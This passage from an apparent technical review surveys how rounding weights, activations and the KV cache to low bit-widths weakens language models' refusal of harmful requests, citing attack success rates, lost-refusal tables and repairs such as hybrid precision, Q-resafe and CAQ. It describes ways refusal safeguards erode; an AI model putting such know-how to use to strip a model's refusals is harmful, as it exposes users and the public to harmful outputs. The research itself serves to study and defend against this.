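| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | Not comparable | −1.2 |

The mixed 4/6 recipe is the most relevant to hybrid-precision protection. It keeps the value and down matrices of some layers at 6 bits, which makes their rounding steps about four times finer, and rounds most other weights exactly as the default format does. If errors in those matrices had caused the shift, the recipe should have removed most of it. Instead, the shift was 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the default, though the difference could be due to chance.

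Restoring some weights can in principle cause a larger shift, because their errors may have been cancelling opposing errors in the other weights. A method that ignores the sign of the weights' effects when protecting them can therefore make a particular quantized copy less safe, even if it makes copies more faithful to the original model on average.

The recipe aims at general quality, so its failure is weak evidence that protecting weights chosen with a safety score would also fail. The success of Q4_K_M is equally weak evidence that protecting them would work. Q4_K_M also mixes 4- and 6-bit matrices and did not shift either model significantly, but it rounds differently and ran in different software. AWQ's effect depended on the model. It left Llama almost unchanged, at +1.0 point, but reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift. Kaya found no measure that predicted which quantized copies would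 change.

### Requests near the boundary

Some researchers look for the damage in a model's weakest decisions instead of in particular weights. The margin of a decision is how strongly the model prefers its choice, so a refusal with a small margin is close to becoming an answer. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied sixteen language models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their formula for the margin after quantization:

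m′ ≈ c × m + b

where m is the original margin and c is usually below 1, so that margins shrink. Suppose c is 0.8 and b is −0.5. A refusal with a margin of 0.5 would end up at −0.1 and become an answer, while one with a margin of 3 would fall to 1.9 and remain a refusal. Shrinkage alone can't reverse a decision, because multiplying a positive number by 0.8 leaves it positive. It only brings the decision closer to the boundary, where the offset b or some further error can tip it over.

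*Sirius-Tiamat* describes an exception to this pattern, a small model that makes decisions without writing text and whose margins hardly shrank at 4 bits. The fitted c was 1.01 and b was −0.43, which amounts to a shift in one direction. There was also random variation, which grew as the number of bits fell.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) explains reversals by random variation alone. If rounding adds noise with a standard deviation σ to the margin, a decision reverses with probability

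P(reversal) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. This gives 16% for a margin equal to σ, 2.3% for 2σ and 0.1% for 3σ. The paper tests the formula on reward models, which score replies for use in training. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of reversals had original margins below 2σ, though the formula predicted too many reversals overall.

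Under either theory, the decisions that change are mostly uncertain ones. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one decision model gave its top answer a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 90% of the reversals in the Q4_K_M copy. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found a strong link between uncertainty and changed answers in 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without changing the overall bias score.

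The closest work on refusal is *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* by Razan and Shivam (2026). According to Kaya's summary, they compared real 4-bit errors with random weight noise and measured the margin at the first token of the reply. As expected, the refusals that were weakest in the original model broke, but more broke than the noise model predicted. Rounding may therefore do more harm than random errors of the same size, at least to the first token. Kaya's comparison of full replies found no consistent difference in either direction.

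The margin also helps explain why noise can raise the attack success rate in one test and leave it unchanged in another. If a model refuses nearly every request, noise can turn many refusals into answers but few answers into refusals. In Kaya's free start, Llama already complied with 45% of the prompts, so changes in the two directions could roughly cancel.

Protecting weights would help some refusals much more than others. If it halved σ, a refusal with a margin equal to the old σ would break 2.3% of the time instead of 16%. A refusal with a margin of a tenth of the old σ would still break 42% of the time instead of 46%. Whether the model refused the most borderline requests would remain unpredictable unless protection removed almost all of the error.

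Different quantization methods also tend to cause large errors on the same texts. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on web text. The errors of the two methods in a pair had an average correlation of 0.82 across texts. Chang and colleagues link this to errors growing and accumulating from layer to layer. This doesn't contradict Kaya's finding that copies of the same model shift differently, since two methods can cause errors of similar size on the same text but push the reply in opposite directions. The correlation suggests that an error's harm depends on how later layers process it as well as on the weight that produced it.

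### How widely the damage spreads across layers

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested whether restoring a few layers is enough to recover the accuracy lost to quantization. They rounded nine models to 4 bits, raised one layer at a time to 8 bits, and measured how much accuracy returned on 22 tasks. Then they restored layers together, starting with those that had helped most. On average, restoring 20% of the layers recovered half of the lost accuracy, 49% recovered three quarters, and 73% recovered nine tenths.

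The damage is therefore widespread but uneven, as protecting the most helpful fifth of the layers recovers about half of the loss. In Qwen3-8B, however, protecting three layers recovered nearly all of it.

Finding the right layers without testing each one was harder. Hu and Ramachandran tried choosing layers by changes in the activity of their attention heads, by how much the model's answers depended on them, and by unusual weights or large rounding errors. None of these shortcuts worked across models. In Qwen3-8B, the three layers that mattered had some of the smallest rounding errors, and restoring them removed only about 7% of the total error in the weights.

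They also compared two ways to use an extra 0.146 bits per weight. One gave every group of 128 weights its own scale, instead of one scale per row. The other restored the most helpful layers to 8 bits. Finer scales recovered more of the accuracy gap between 4 and 8 bits in all eight models compared, by 21 to 52 percentage points. However, the extra bits were enough to restore only about one layer, and most popular 4-bit formats already use groups of 128 or fewer, so they already include the improvement from finer scales.

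These results concern general accuracy, which draws on many abilities, and refusal could depend on fewer layers. Hu and Ramachandran also restored only whole layers, and they say that protecting individual weights remains untested. Their results are still a reason not to assume that the layers where a computation happens are the ones that need more bits.

### Breaking refusal and preserving it

The main argument for a small safety-critical set is that refusal fails when researchers remove or alter a few per cent of the weights or neurons. But protecting those units is enough to preserve refusal only if errors in the other weights do little to weaken it.

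An invented example shows how this condition can fail. Suppose 1,000 weights contribute to a refusal margin of 4. Ten of them contribute 0.5 each, and the other 990 together contribute −1. Deleting the ten would lower the margin to −1 and break refusal, so a pruning score would correctly identify them as critical. Now suppose rounding gives every contribution an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The margin then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √1000, or 3.16. Keeping the ten critical weights exact reduces it only to 0.1 × √990, or 3.15. The chance that rounding breaks this refusal is about 10% either way.

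The ten weights are essential to refusal, but protecting them is nearly useless because almost all of the error comes from non-critical weights. Protecting the ten would help more if rounding errors in them had a much larger effect than rounding errors in other weights. Scores based on deletion, such as SNIP, don't measure the effect of rounding errors.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found such a mismatch in a real model. They quantized one layer at a time and measured how much the loss on safety data rose. The layers that raised it most were not consistently the ones that the two pruning scores, SNIP and Wanda, ranked highest. The same was true when they added random noise to one layer at a time.

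They then used the rankings to choose which layers to train further to make refusal more robust. Choosing layers by their sensitivity to noise and quantization gave the lowest attack success rate under every disturbance they tried. They trained the chosen layers rather than keeping them at higher precision, and they compared only whole layers, so a safety score could still work within a layer. But Chen and colleagues used the SNIP formula in their hybrid, and this evidence suggests it can direct the extra bits to the wrong layers.

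Another result from Liu and colleagues gives more support to the idea that rounding harms refusal in particular. Storing the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 4 bits raised its attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 10.7% to 21.0%. The weakest random noise they added to the weights did more general damage, with a perplexity of 10.4 compared with 9.0 after quantization, but raised the ASR only to 14.7%. They did not match the noise to the rounding errors weight by weight, so the difference may come from how the noise was distributed across the weights rather than from anything special about rounding.

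### What a direct test would need

The evidence against a small, findable set of damaged weights has a large gap because none of these studies reports results for a quantized model whose protected weights were chosen by a safety score. Prosvirnin and colleagues come closest. They mention that restoring the original weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model, chosen with the help of the refusal direction, noticeably changed its behaviour, but they give no figures and don't say whether it refused more or less. A good safety score might still identify weights that the general measures miss.

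Kaya's method could test this without a new storage format. After ranking the weights, an experimenter would build two 16-bit models, one with the real rounding errors in only the top-ranked weights and the other with them in only the rest. The second model is equivalent to a hybrid that protects the top-ranked weights. If the shifts roughly add up, as the scaled errors suggest, the two models' shifts should sum to about that of the full 4-bit copy, and their sizes would show how much of the damage each set of weights causes. Repeating the test with random selections of the same size would show whether the ranking matters. The equipment need not be expensive, since Kaya ran the whole study in about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

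## Low precision outside the weights: activations and the KV cache

Keeping every weight at 16 bits would not guarantee that a model still refuses harmful requests, because many systems also round the values the model computes as it runs. They round activations to speed up multiplication and the KV cache to save memory in long conversations.

### Where the errors enter

An error e in a weight w changes its product with an input x by e × x, while an error d in the input changes it by w × d. Storing the weight exactly removes only the e × x error. A weight's error is the same for every prompt, but activation errors vary because the software rounds activations again for each token.

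Errors from quantizing activations enter the feed-forward part of a layer at two points, before the first matrix and before the down matrix. Errors in the KV cache enter through attention. The cache stores a key and a value for every token in each layer. To produce the next token, the model compares a query with all the earlier keys, turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, and averages the values using those shares. An error in a value distorts the information that a token passes on. An error in a key changes how much attention the token gets, and raising its score by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 2.7. Because the model reads the cache again for each new token, one error can affect the whole reply.

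### The bit-width at which refusal collapses

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured the effect in nine main models at six cache bit-widths from 8 to 2, with all weights at 16 bits. The main measure is the share of lost refusals, which are requests that the original model refused but the model with the quantized cache answered. The table gives this share as a percentage for the 520 AdvBench requests.

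| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit cache | Lost at 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0 | 0.2 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 2.7 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 93.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 20.1 | 83.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 43.7 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
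| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 50.0 |

The paper places the collapse at 6 bits for Qwen, 4 for Mistral-7B, and 2 for LLaMA and Gemma. The Qwen figure comes from a smaller set of direct harmful requests, on which the model lost 28% of its refusals at 6 bits and 83% at 5 bits.

The paper calls the collapse silent because it may not show up in perplexity, but its two leading examples are weak. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, but its overall refusal rate also barely changed, from 63.1% to 61.9%. The model answered 50 requests it had refused before and refused 44 it had answered. Counting only the first group makes borderline decisions that changed in both directions look like a large loss of refusals.

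Qwen's loss is real, but any ordinary quality check would detect it. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits and to about 45,000 at 4 bits, where it also refused 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of a loss that is easy to miss, since its refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6% while its perplexity rose only from 5.3 to 6.7.

The damage also occurs in ordinary serving software. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 99 of 100 AdvBench requests at 16 bits, but with vLLM's 8-bit floating-point cache it refused 93 in one format and 69 in another. The worse format uses more of its 8 bits for range and fewer for precision. A cache labelled "8-bit" can therefore be much less accurate than one that uses the evenly spaced 8-bit steps in the table.

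The measured refusal rate also depends on how researchers count refusals. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dropped 70% of the cached tokens instead of rounding them. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keyword search, but a trained classifier found no loss. Human labels matched the classifier's on 53 of the 56 replies where the two methods disagreed. The model had mostly kept refusing, but in less standard words. *Alignment Collapse* used a classifier whose labels matched human labels on 94% of 200 replies.

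### One scale for unequal channels

The paper traces the differences between models to how the quantizer sets its scale. Each key or value is a list of numbers, one per channel, and a few channels have far larger numbers than the rest. As in a group of weights, these outliers make a shared scale coarser for the other channels.

In an invented example, three channels use the symmetric 4-bit format, with stored numbers from −7 to 7. Channel A is an outlier that reaches 14.0 in the cache, while B reaches only 1.4 and C 0.7. A shared scale gives all three channels a step of 14.0 / 7 = 2.0, while separate scales give A, B and C steps of 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1.

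| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, original | 12.6 | 0.84 | −0.33 |
| Harmless prompt, original | 13.1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| Harmful prompt, shared scale | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless prompt, shared scale | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful prompt, separate scales | 12.0 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Harmless prompt, separate scales | 14.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Separate scales help if the model relies on channel B to recognise a harmful request, because they preserve the difference between the two prompts that the shared scale erases. They don't help if the model relies on channel A, because A's step is 2.0 either way.

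The paper derives a formula for the share of squared error that separate scales remove from the channels carrying refusal:

reduction = 1 − (average of R² over those channels) / (largest R²)

Here R is the range of values in a channel. B's range is a tenth of A's, so the reduction is 1 − 0.01, or 99%, for B and zero for A.

Measurements in Qwen's first layer partly support this account. Rounding that layer's cache to 3 bits with one shared scale lost 82.9% of refusals, while using separate scales lost 21.4%. Rounding only the outliers, which make up 5% of the channels, lost 16.1%, while rounding a random 5% lost none, so the choice of channels evidently matters. But rounding the weakest half of the channels also lost none, so the important ones seem to lie mostly between the outliers and the weakest half.

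The claim that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the representation as a whole has less support. It follows from the paper's assumption that the directions that carry refusal contain that much less of the signal than average. The paper measured 8.2 times as much error along the refusal direction in Qwen's most sensitive layer as in Mistral's. But Qwen's total error was also 4.5 times as large, so the share of its error along that direction was less than twice Mistral's.

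### A diagnostic with 20 prompts

The proposed diagnostic estimates whether separate scales will help a given model. It first rounds the cache of one layer at a time on at least 50 prompts, to find the most sensitive layer and count how many others are sensitive. On 20 prompts, it then compares a shared scale with separate scales in the most sensitive layer:

score = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale)

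The paper calls this score Per-Channel Reduction and uses it to distinguish three failure modes:

- In "outlier-crushes-safety", the score is above 70%. Refusal depends on ordinary channels that the outliers' large step wipes out, and finer scales should fix it.
- In "outlier-as-safety", the score is below 30%. Refusal depends on the outliers themselves, so the sensitive layers have to stay at 16 bits.
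- In "multi-layer dilution", many layers contribute to the loss, and fixing one is not enough whatever the score.

Models that score between 30% and 70% need a mixture of finer scales and 16-bit layers. None of the eleven models in the paper's main comparison scored below 30%, so the second mode is still a prediction.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) places models on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusal and attributes their positions to post-training, not architecture. Qwen and Mistral-7B illustrate the two ends. When Qwen lost a refusal at 4 bits, its reply differed from the original at the first token in all 465 cases. In Mistral's 50 cases, the median first difference was at the sixth token.

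The 20-prompt score is unreliable because it varies with the choice of prompts. Qwen scored 54.5% on the team's own prompts but 74.2% on AdvBench, which crosses the 70% boundary. Under the published rule, the higher score would call for finer scales alone, but these reduced Qwen's lost refusals only from 90.3% to 88.2%. For Mistral-7B, random sets of 20 prompts gave scores from 0% to 100%.

### What the fixes achieve and what they cost

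The next table shows the paper's chosen fixes. "Finer scales" means one scale and offset for every 64 channels. The average bits are calculated from the bit-widths, assuming 16 bits each for the scale and offset.

| Model | Base bits | Fix | Average bits | Lost before (%) | Lost after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 4.9 | 90.3 | 1.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 9.1 | 43.8 | 6.9 |
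| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Finer scales | 2.5 | 91.8 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Finer scales | 2.5 | 46.2 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Finer scales | 3.5 | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Finer scales | 3.5 | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Finer scales | 4.5 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Finer scales | 4.5 | 15.2 | 7.3 |

The ninth model, LLaMA, had almost nothing to repair at 4 bits.

These fixes take more memory than the paper reports. It lists overheads of 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi, but those figures are the shares of layers kept at 16 bits. Raising 2 of Qwen's 28 layers from 4 bits to 16 enlarges the cache by 21%, and raising 15 of Phi's 32 layers from 3 bits to 16 triples it. Phi's repaired cache is therefore larger than a uniform 8-bit cache, which lost only 0.6% of refusals. The 3% listed for finer scales is also too low under the assumption above, because an extra half bit per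 value adds 12.5% to a 4-bit cache and 25% to a 2-bit one.

Qwen's result is still the clearest success for selective precision in this field, and the experiment included a control that the tests on weights lacked. Qwen lost 88.9% of its refusals when two other layers, chosen by how much attention they receive, were protected instead, so nearly all of the benefit depended on which layers were protected. The choice barely mattered in Mistral-7B, which lost 10.4% of its refusals when the first two layers stayed at 16 bits and 9.8% when the two chosen by attention did.

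Protecting more layers can increase the loss. Keeping Qwen's first three layers at 16 bits reduced the loss to 0.6%, but also keeping the fourth at 16 bits raised it to 5.8%. The paper suggests that a rounded layer performs poorly on exact inputs. Errors in the fourth layer may also have been cancelling errors elsewhere, as can happen when weights are quantized.

Someone who doesn't want to diagnose each model could use KIVI, an existing cache quantizer that gives every key channel its own scale. At 4 bits, it cut Qwen's lost refusals from 90.3% to 13.8%. At 2 bits, it cut Gemma's from 91.8% to 2.9%. DeepSeek's fell only from 85.3% to 66.4% at 2 bits, although its high diagnostic score predicted a good recovery.

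For caches that drop tokens, the corresponding remedy is to change which tokens they keep. *AnchorKV* (2026) adds a penalty based on a direction in the keys that is associated with harm. A moderate penalty reduced the jailbreak success rate from 68% to 13%, but a much stronger one raised it to 78%.

### Rounding the activations

In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 16 bits and approximated only its activations. They tried two quantization methods and also tried setting the smallest activations to zero, which lets the GPU skip the matching weights.

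| Activations | Perplexity | AdvBench ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8.05 | 0.2 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 9.56 | 41.9 |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit | 10.35 | 55.2 |
| OmniQuant, 8-bit | 9.85 | 33.5 |
| OmniQuant, 4-bit | 10.79 | 47.1 |
| Smallest 25% set to zero | 8.09 | 28.9 |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 8.57 | 57.1 |

If these figures are right, activations are a much greater danger than weights. The 8-bit results are doubtful, though, because Al Hakim and colleagues found that SmoothQuant barely changed the same model's refusals in English. The errors that Zhang, Chen and colleagues report are also only about a fifth to a quarter smaller at 8 bits than at 4, although 8-bit quantization steps should be many times finer. The AWQ results in *Q-resafe*, which shares several authors with this paper, are odd in the same way, with 8-bit copies nearly as unsafe as 4-bit ones.

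The team's experiments with artificial noise don't depend on any quantizer. As they added more noise to the activations of ten models, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to a peak, then fell as the replies turned into nonsense. In Qwen2.5-32B, the ASR reached 37.5% while perplexity rose only from 5.74 to 5.81. These peaks are worst cases, because the team searched for the noise level that did the most harm. Noise in the first four to seven layers caused most of the damage, but the most sensitive cache layer was much deeper in some models.

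Zhang and colleagues added noise to the sensitive layers during safety training instead of raising precision, so that the model learned to refuse despite the noise. Under the most harmful noise, Llama's attack success rate was 0.2%, compared with 61.8% after the same training without noise.

### Weights or cache?

The best place for extra bits depends on the model. Qwen-2.5-7B kept most of its refusals in English with 4-bit weights but lost nearly all of them with a 4-bit cache, so it makes much more sense to keep its first two cache layers at 16 bits than any of its weights. A 4-bit cache did Llama-3.1-8B almost no harm, but 4-bit GPTQ weights halved its safe replies in Arabic. The two models were tested differently, but the contrast is large enough that it is worth checking the cache before protecting any weights.

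Protecting cache layers also takes little memory for short conversations. In a model with Llama-3.1-8B's dimensions, raising two layers of the cache from 4 bits to 16 takes about 6 KB extra per token, or 61 MB for 10,000 tokens. Raising 1% of the weights the same way takes 120 MB. However, all users share the weights, while each conversation needs its own cache, so protecting the cache takes more memory than protecting the weights when two or more conversations of that length run at once.

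Protecting only the keys might halve the extra memory needed in some models. At 4 bits, rounding only Qwen's keys removed 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only its values removed 0.6%. In Mistral-7B the figures were 11.6% and 8.8%, so both would need protection there. *Alignment Collapse* did not test keeping only the keys of the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. It also kept all weights at 16 bits, so its results don't show whether a cache that is safe with those weights remains safe with 4-bit weights.

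## Other ways to keep refusal in a small model

Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits, as in the main tests of hybrid precision, takes an average of 11.2 bits per weight. Several other methods take less memory, and there is stronger evidence that some of them restore refusal.

### More bits for every weight

Storing every weight in 8 bits takes less memory than a hybrid of 4 and 16 bits once the protected fraction exceeds a third. This approach needs no safety data or ranking of weights. It assumes only that smaller rounding errors do less harm. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed significantly in compliance, which supports that assumption. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, which covers eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, also supports it. At 4 bits, the refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell significantly in four models,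 by up to 18.5 points. At 8 bits, only one model changed significantly, and its refusal rate rose by 10.2 points.

A small model can stop refusing without producing anything harmful, so the drop in refusals also overstates the safety loss from 4-bit quantization in these models. Refusals fell by 4.7 points on average according to a keyword detector, but harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points in measurements calibrated against human labels.

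LLM.int8(), the 8-bit format in this comparison, rounds activations as well as weights, which makes an answer depend on the other requests in the same batch. In six models, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization did. The effect disappeared when activations stayed at 16 bits, so an 8-bit format that rounds only the weights is a better choice for anyone who needs repeatable refusals.

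Staying at 4 bits and using smaller groups takes less memory than raising the bit width. Going from groups of 64 to groups of 32 adds half a bit per weight for the extra scales and offsets. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the quantization steps shrink by about 10% and the variance of the rounding errors by about a fifth. That is a modest gain, and in Kaya's tests smaller groups reduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift only from 6.2 to 4.1 points.

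Hybrid precision could do better than smaller groups with the same half bit. That is enough to keep one weight in 24 at 16 bits, or one in eight at 8 bits, if the protected weights form blocks or matrices that need no position data. To match smaller groups, those weights would have to account for only about a fifth of the variance in the refusal margin. Matching uniform 8-bit storage is far harder, because the protected third of the weights would have to account for 99.7% of that variance.

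### Q-resafe: training after quantization

For their test of hybrid precision, Chen and colleagues left out the training that Q-resafe normally involves. The full method keeps no weight at 16 bits and works as follows:

1. The original and the quantized model both reply to each prompt in a calibration set. The original's reply becomes the preferred one and the quantized model's the rejected one.
2. The software selects the quantized model's top-ranked weights by SNIP score and updates the selection as training proceeds.
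3. Training adjusts two matrices, A and B, whose product AB is the change to a weight matrix. A mask limits the training to entries linked to the selected weights.
4. The software rounds AB to the low-precision format of the quantized weights and adds it to them.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to teach a model from pairs of better and worse replies. For one pair, the loss is

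loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. P is a reply's probability under the model in training, P₀ is its probability under the quantized model before training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both logarithms inside the brackets start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.693. It falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Chen and colleagues set β to a low value, 0.01. Doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one would then lower the loss only to 0.686, so training can move the model a long way from its starting point.

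Q-resafe labels replies as preferred or rejected solely by which model wrote them. If the quantized copy refuses a harmful request that the original answers, as often happened with Kaya's copy of Llama-3.2-3B, the training makes the copy more likely to answer. Q-resafe therefore depends on the original's behaviour being worth copying, and on having the original or another well-aligned model available to write the preferred replies.

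Chen and colleagues varied the share of trainable weights in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained each copy for one pass through UltraChat, the collection of ordinary conversations. The next table shows the results. MT-Bench is a test of general ability scored from 1 to 10.

| Share of weights trained | ASR (%) | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2 | – | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 13.9 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
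| 0.4 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The table supports the claim that training restores refusal, but not Chen and colleagues' claim that identifying safety-critical weights is essential. They cite the 42.2% in the first row as proof, but that row is a copy with no training, and the copy in which every weight was trainable tied for the lowest ASR. Selecting weights saved time but did not protect general ability, since MT-Bench scores rose with the share of weights trained. Training a random 60% of the weights might have worked as well.

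Even the saving in time is hard to explain, because the published algorithm calculates the full gradient and then discards the part that the mask excludes, which should take nearly as long as using all of it. Masking the product AB would confine the change to the selected weights, but the algorithm masks A and B separately, and changing one number in A changes a whole row of AB.

The preference training also appears to be responsible for the improvement in other comparisons. Starting from a copy quantized with QLoRA, ordinary DPO lowered the ASR to 2.4% in 3.8 GPU hours, and Q-resafe did the same in 1.2 GPU hours. Supervised fine-tuning, which only imitates good replies, left the ASR at 26.9%. For a copy quantized with LLM-QAT, the ASR was 1.5% after DPO, 1.6% after Q-resafe and 12.4% after supervised fine-tuning.

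Most of the damage repaired in these tests probably did not come from rounding. The starting ASR of 42.2% is almost exactly that of the QLoRA copy after fine-tuning on benign data. Chen and colleagues also patched copies in three common formats that need no fine-tuning, which is closer to the problem that hybrid precision addresses:

| Format | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 19.2 | 5.2 |
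| NF4, 4-bit | 23.9 | 5.5 |
| FP4, 4-bit | 35.2 | 6.0 |

It is unclear which test produced these results. If they come from the ordinary test, on which the 16-bit model scored 0.3%, then 19.2% is far too high for an 8-bit copy. If they come from the decoding attack, on which the 16-bit model scored 18% to 30%, the patched copies are safer than the original. That would mean the method added refusal training instead of undoing rounding errors. The added training may be useful, but the patched copies would need to be tested for over-refusal.

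The patched 4-bit model takes up about 4.4 bits per weight. Training needs more memory, and Chen and colleagues used four 40 GB GPUs. They give the width of the matrices A and B as 2,048 in one place and 128 in another. At 2,048, together they hold as many numbers as a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, so using them saves no space.

Q-resafe is a better choice than hybrid precision whenever memory is tight and the developer can train the model. It can also repair damage from fine-tuning, which keeping weights at 16 bits cannot do. Hybrid precision is easier to justify when further training is unacceptable, for instance because training could change behaviour the developer has already tested.

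### A quantizer that compares the chat model with its base model

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, argue that preserving outputs on sample text, as GPTQ and AWQ do, is the wrong target, because it gives no special weight to what the model learned in post-training. Their method, Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ), also uses the base model, which has not been through post-training. Its loss is

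loss = KL(chat ‖ copy) − α × KL(base ‖ copy)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are identical. The first term pulls the copy's next-token probabilities towards those of the chat model, over the chat model's 500 most likely tokens. The second pushes them away from those of the base model, over the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat and base models. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

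CAQ does not train the weights. It extends AWQ's scaling by using an adjustable matrix T, instead of separate factors, for each weight matrix W and its inputs X:

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

With a matrix, CAQ can also rotate the values, which spreads outliers over many channels. It searches for the T with the lowest loss, merges it into the weights so that the finished model runs no slower, and then rounds the weights with GPTQ. For Llama-2-7B, the search took 26 minutes on one A100, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, which CAQ builds on. The calibration data are 128 samples of Wikipedia text and include no harmful requests.

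The loss has a flaw that can be seen in an example with a two-word vocabulary. Suppose the chat model starts its reply with a refusal word 90% of the time and the base model does so 20% of the time.

| Copy's probability of refusal | KL(chat ‖ copy) | KL(base ‖ copy) | Loss at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 1.36 | −1.02 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 3.19 | −2.24 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 5.03 | −3.40 |

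As in the example with α = 0.75, the unfiltered loss at α = 1 is lower when the copy overshoots the chat model than when it matches it, and the loss keeps falling without limit as the overshoot grows. Wee and colleagues argue in an appendix that this loss is lowest when the two models match, but their own experiments fit the overshoot result. With α = 1 and no token filtering, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose to 69,031, whereas with filtering it stayed at 8.43. In practice the filter and the limited freedom of T seem to keep the overshoot small, but any overshoot on refusals would make the model refuse more than the original does.

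Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test, in per cent.

| Model | 16-bit chat model | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

CAQ recovered about half of the accuracy that OSTQuant lost on Llama-3.1-8B, most of it on Llama-2-7B and little on Qwen2-7B. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because the team chose the best setting on the same test they used to report results. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy varied irregularly between 57.0% and 60.1% as they changed α and the number of tokens.

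The greater weakness is that these SafetyBench results are little evidence about refusal, since Llama-3.1-8B scored the same on the test before and after another team removed its refusal. Wee and colleagues also found that CAQ gave the lowest attack success rate on AdvBench, but they ran it only on Qwen2-7B. Wikipedia text is also an odd choice for locating refusal, because the differences between a chat model and its base model on that text reflect post-training in general. Harmful requests in chat format might work better.

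CAQ is most attractive when activations must also be quantized to 4 bits, because keeping some weights at higher precision doesn't reduce activation errors. It requires a published base model, and nobody has shown that it helps when only the weights are quantized, which is the case hybrid precision is designed for.

### Q-realign: a safety term for harmful requests

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to restore refusal in a model that has lost some of it through fine-tuning.

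The method starts with a probe for each layer, a simple formula that uses the layer's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Tan and colleagues fit the probes on the safe model, before fine-tuning, with 500 requests of each kind. For a request with activations h, the probe calculates z = w · h + b and classifies the request as harmful if z is positive. Each probe was right more than 90% of the time.

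The software then quantizes the fine-tuned model layer by layer, with a separate loss for each kind of request:

harmless: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²
harmful: λ × log(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

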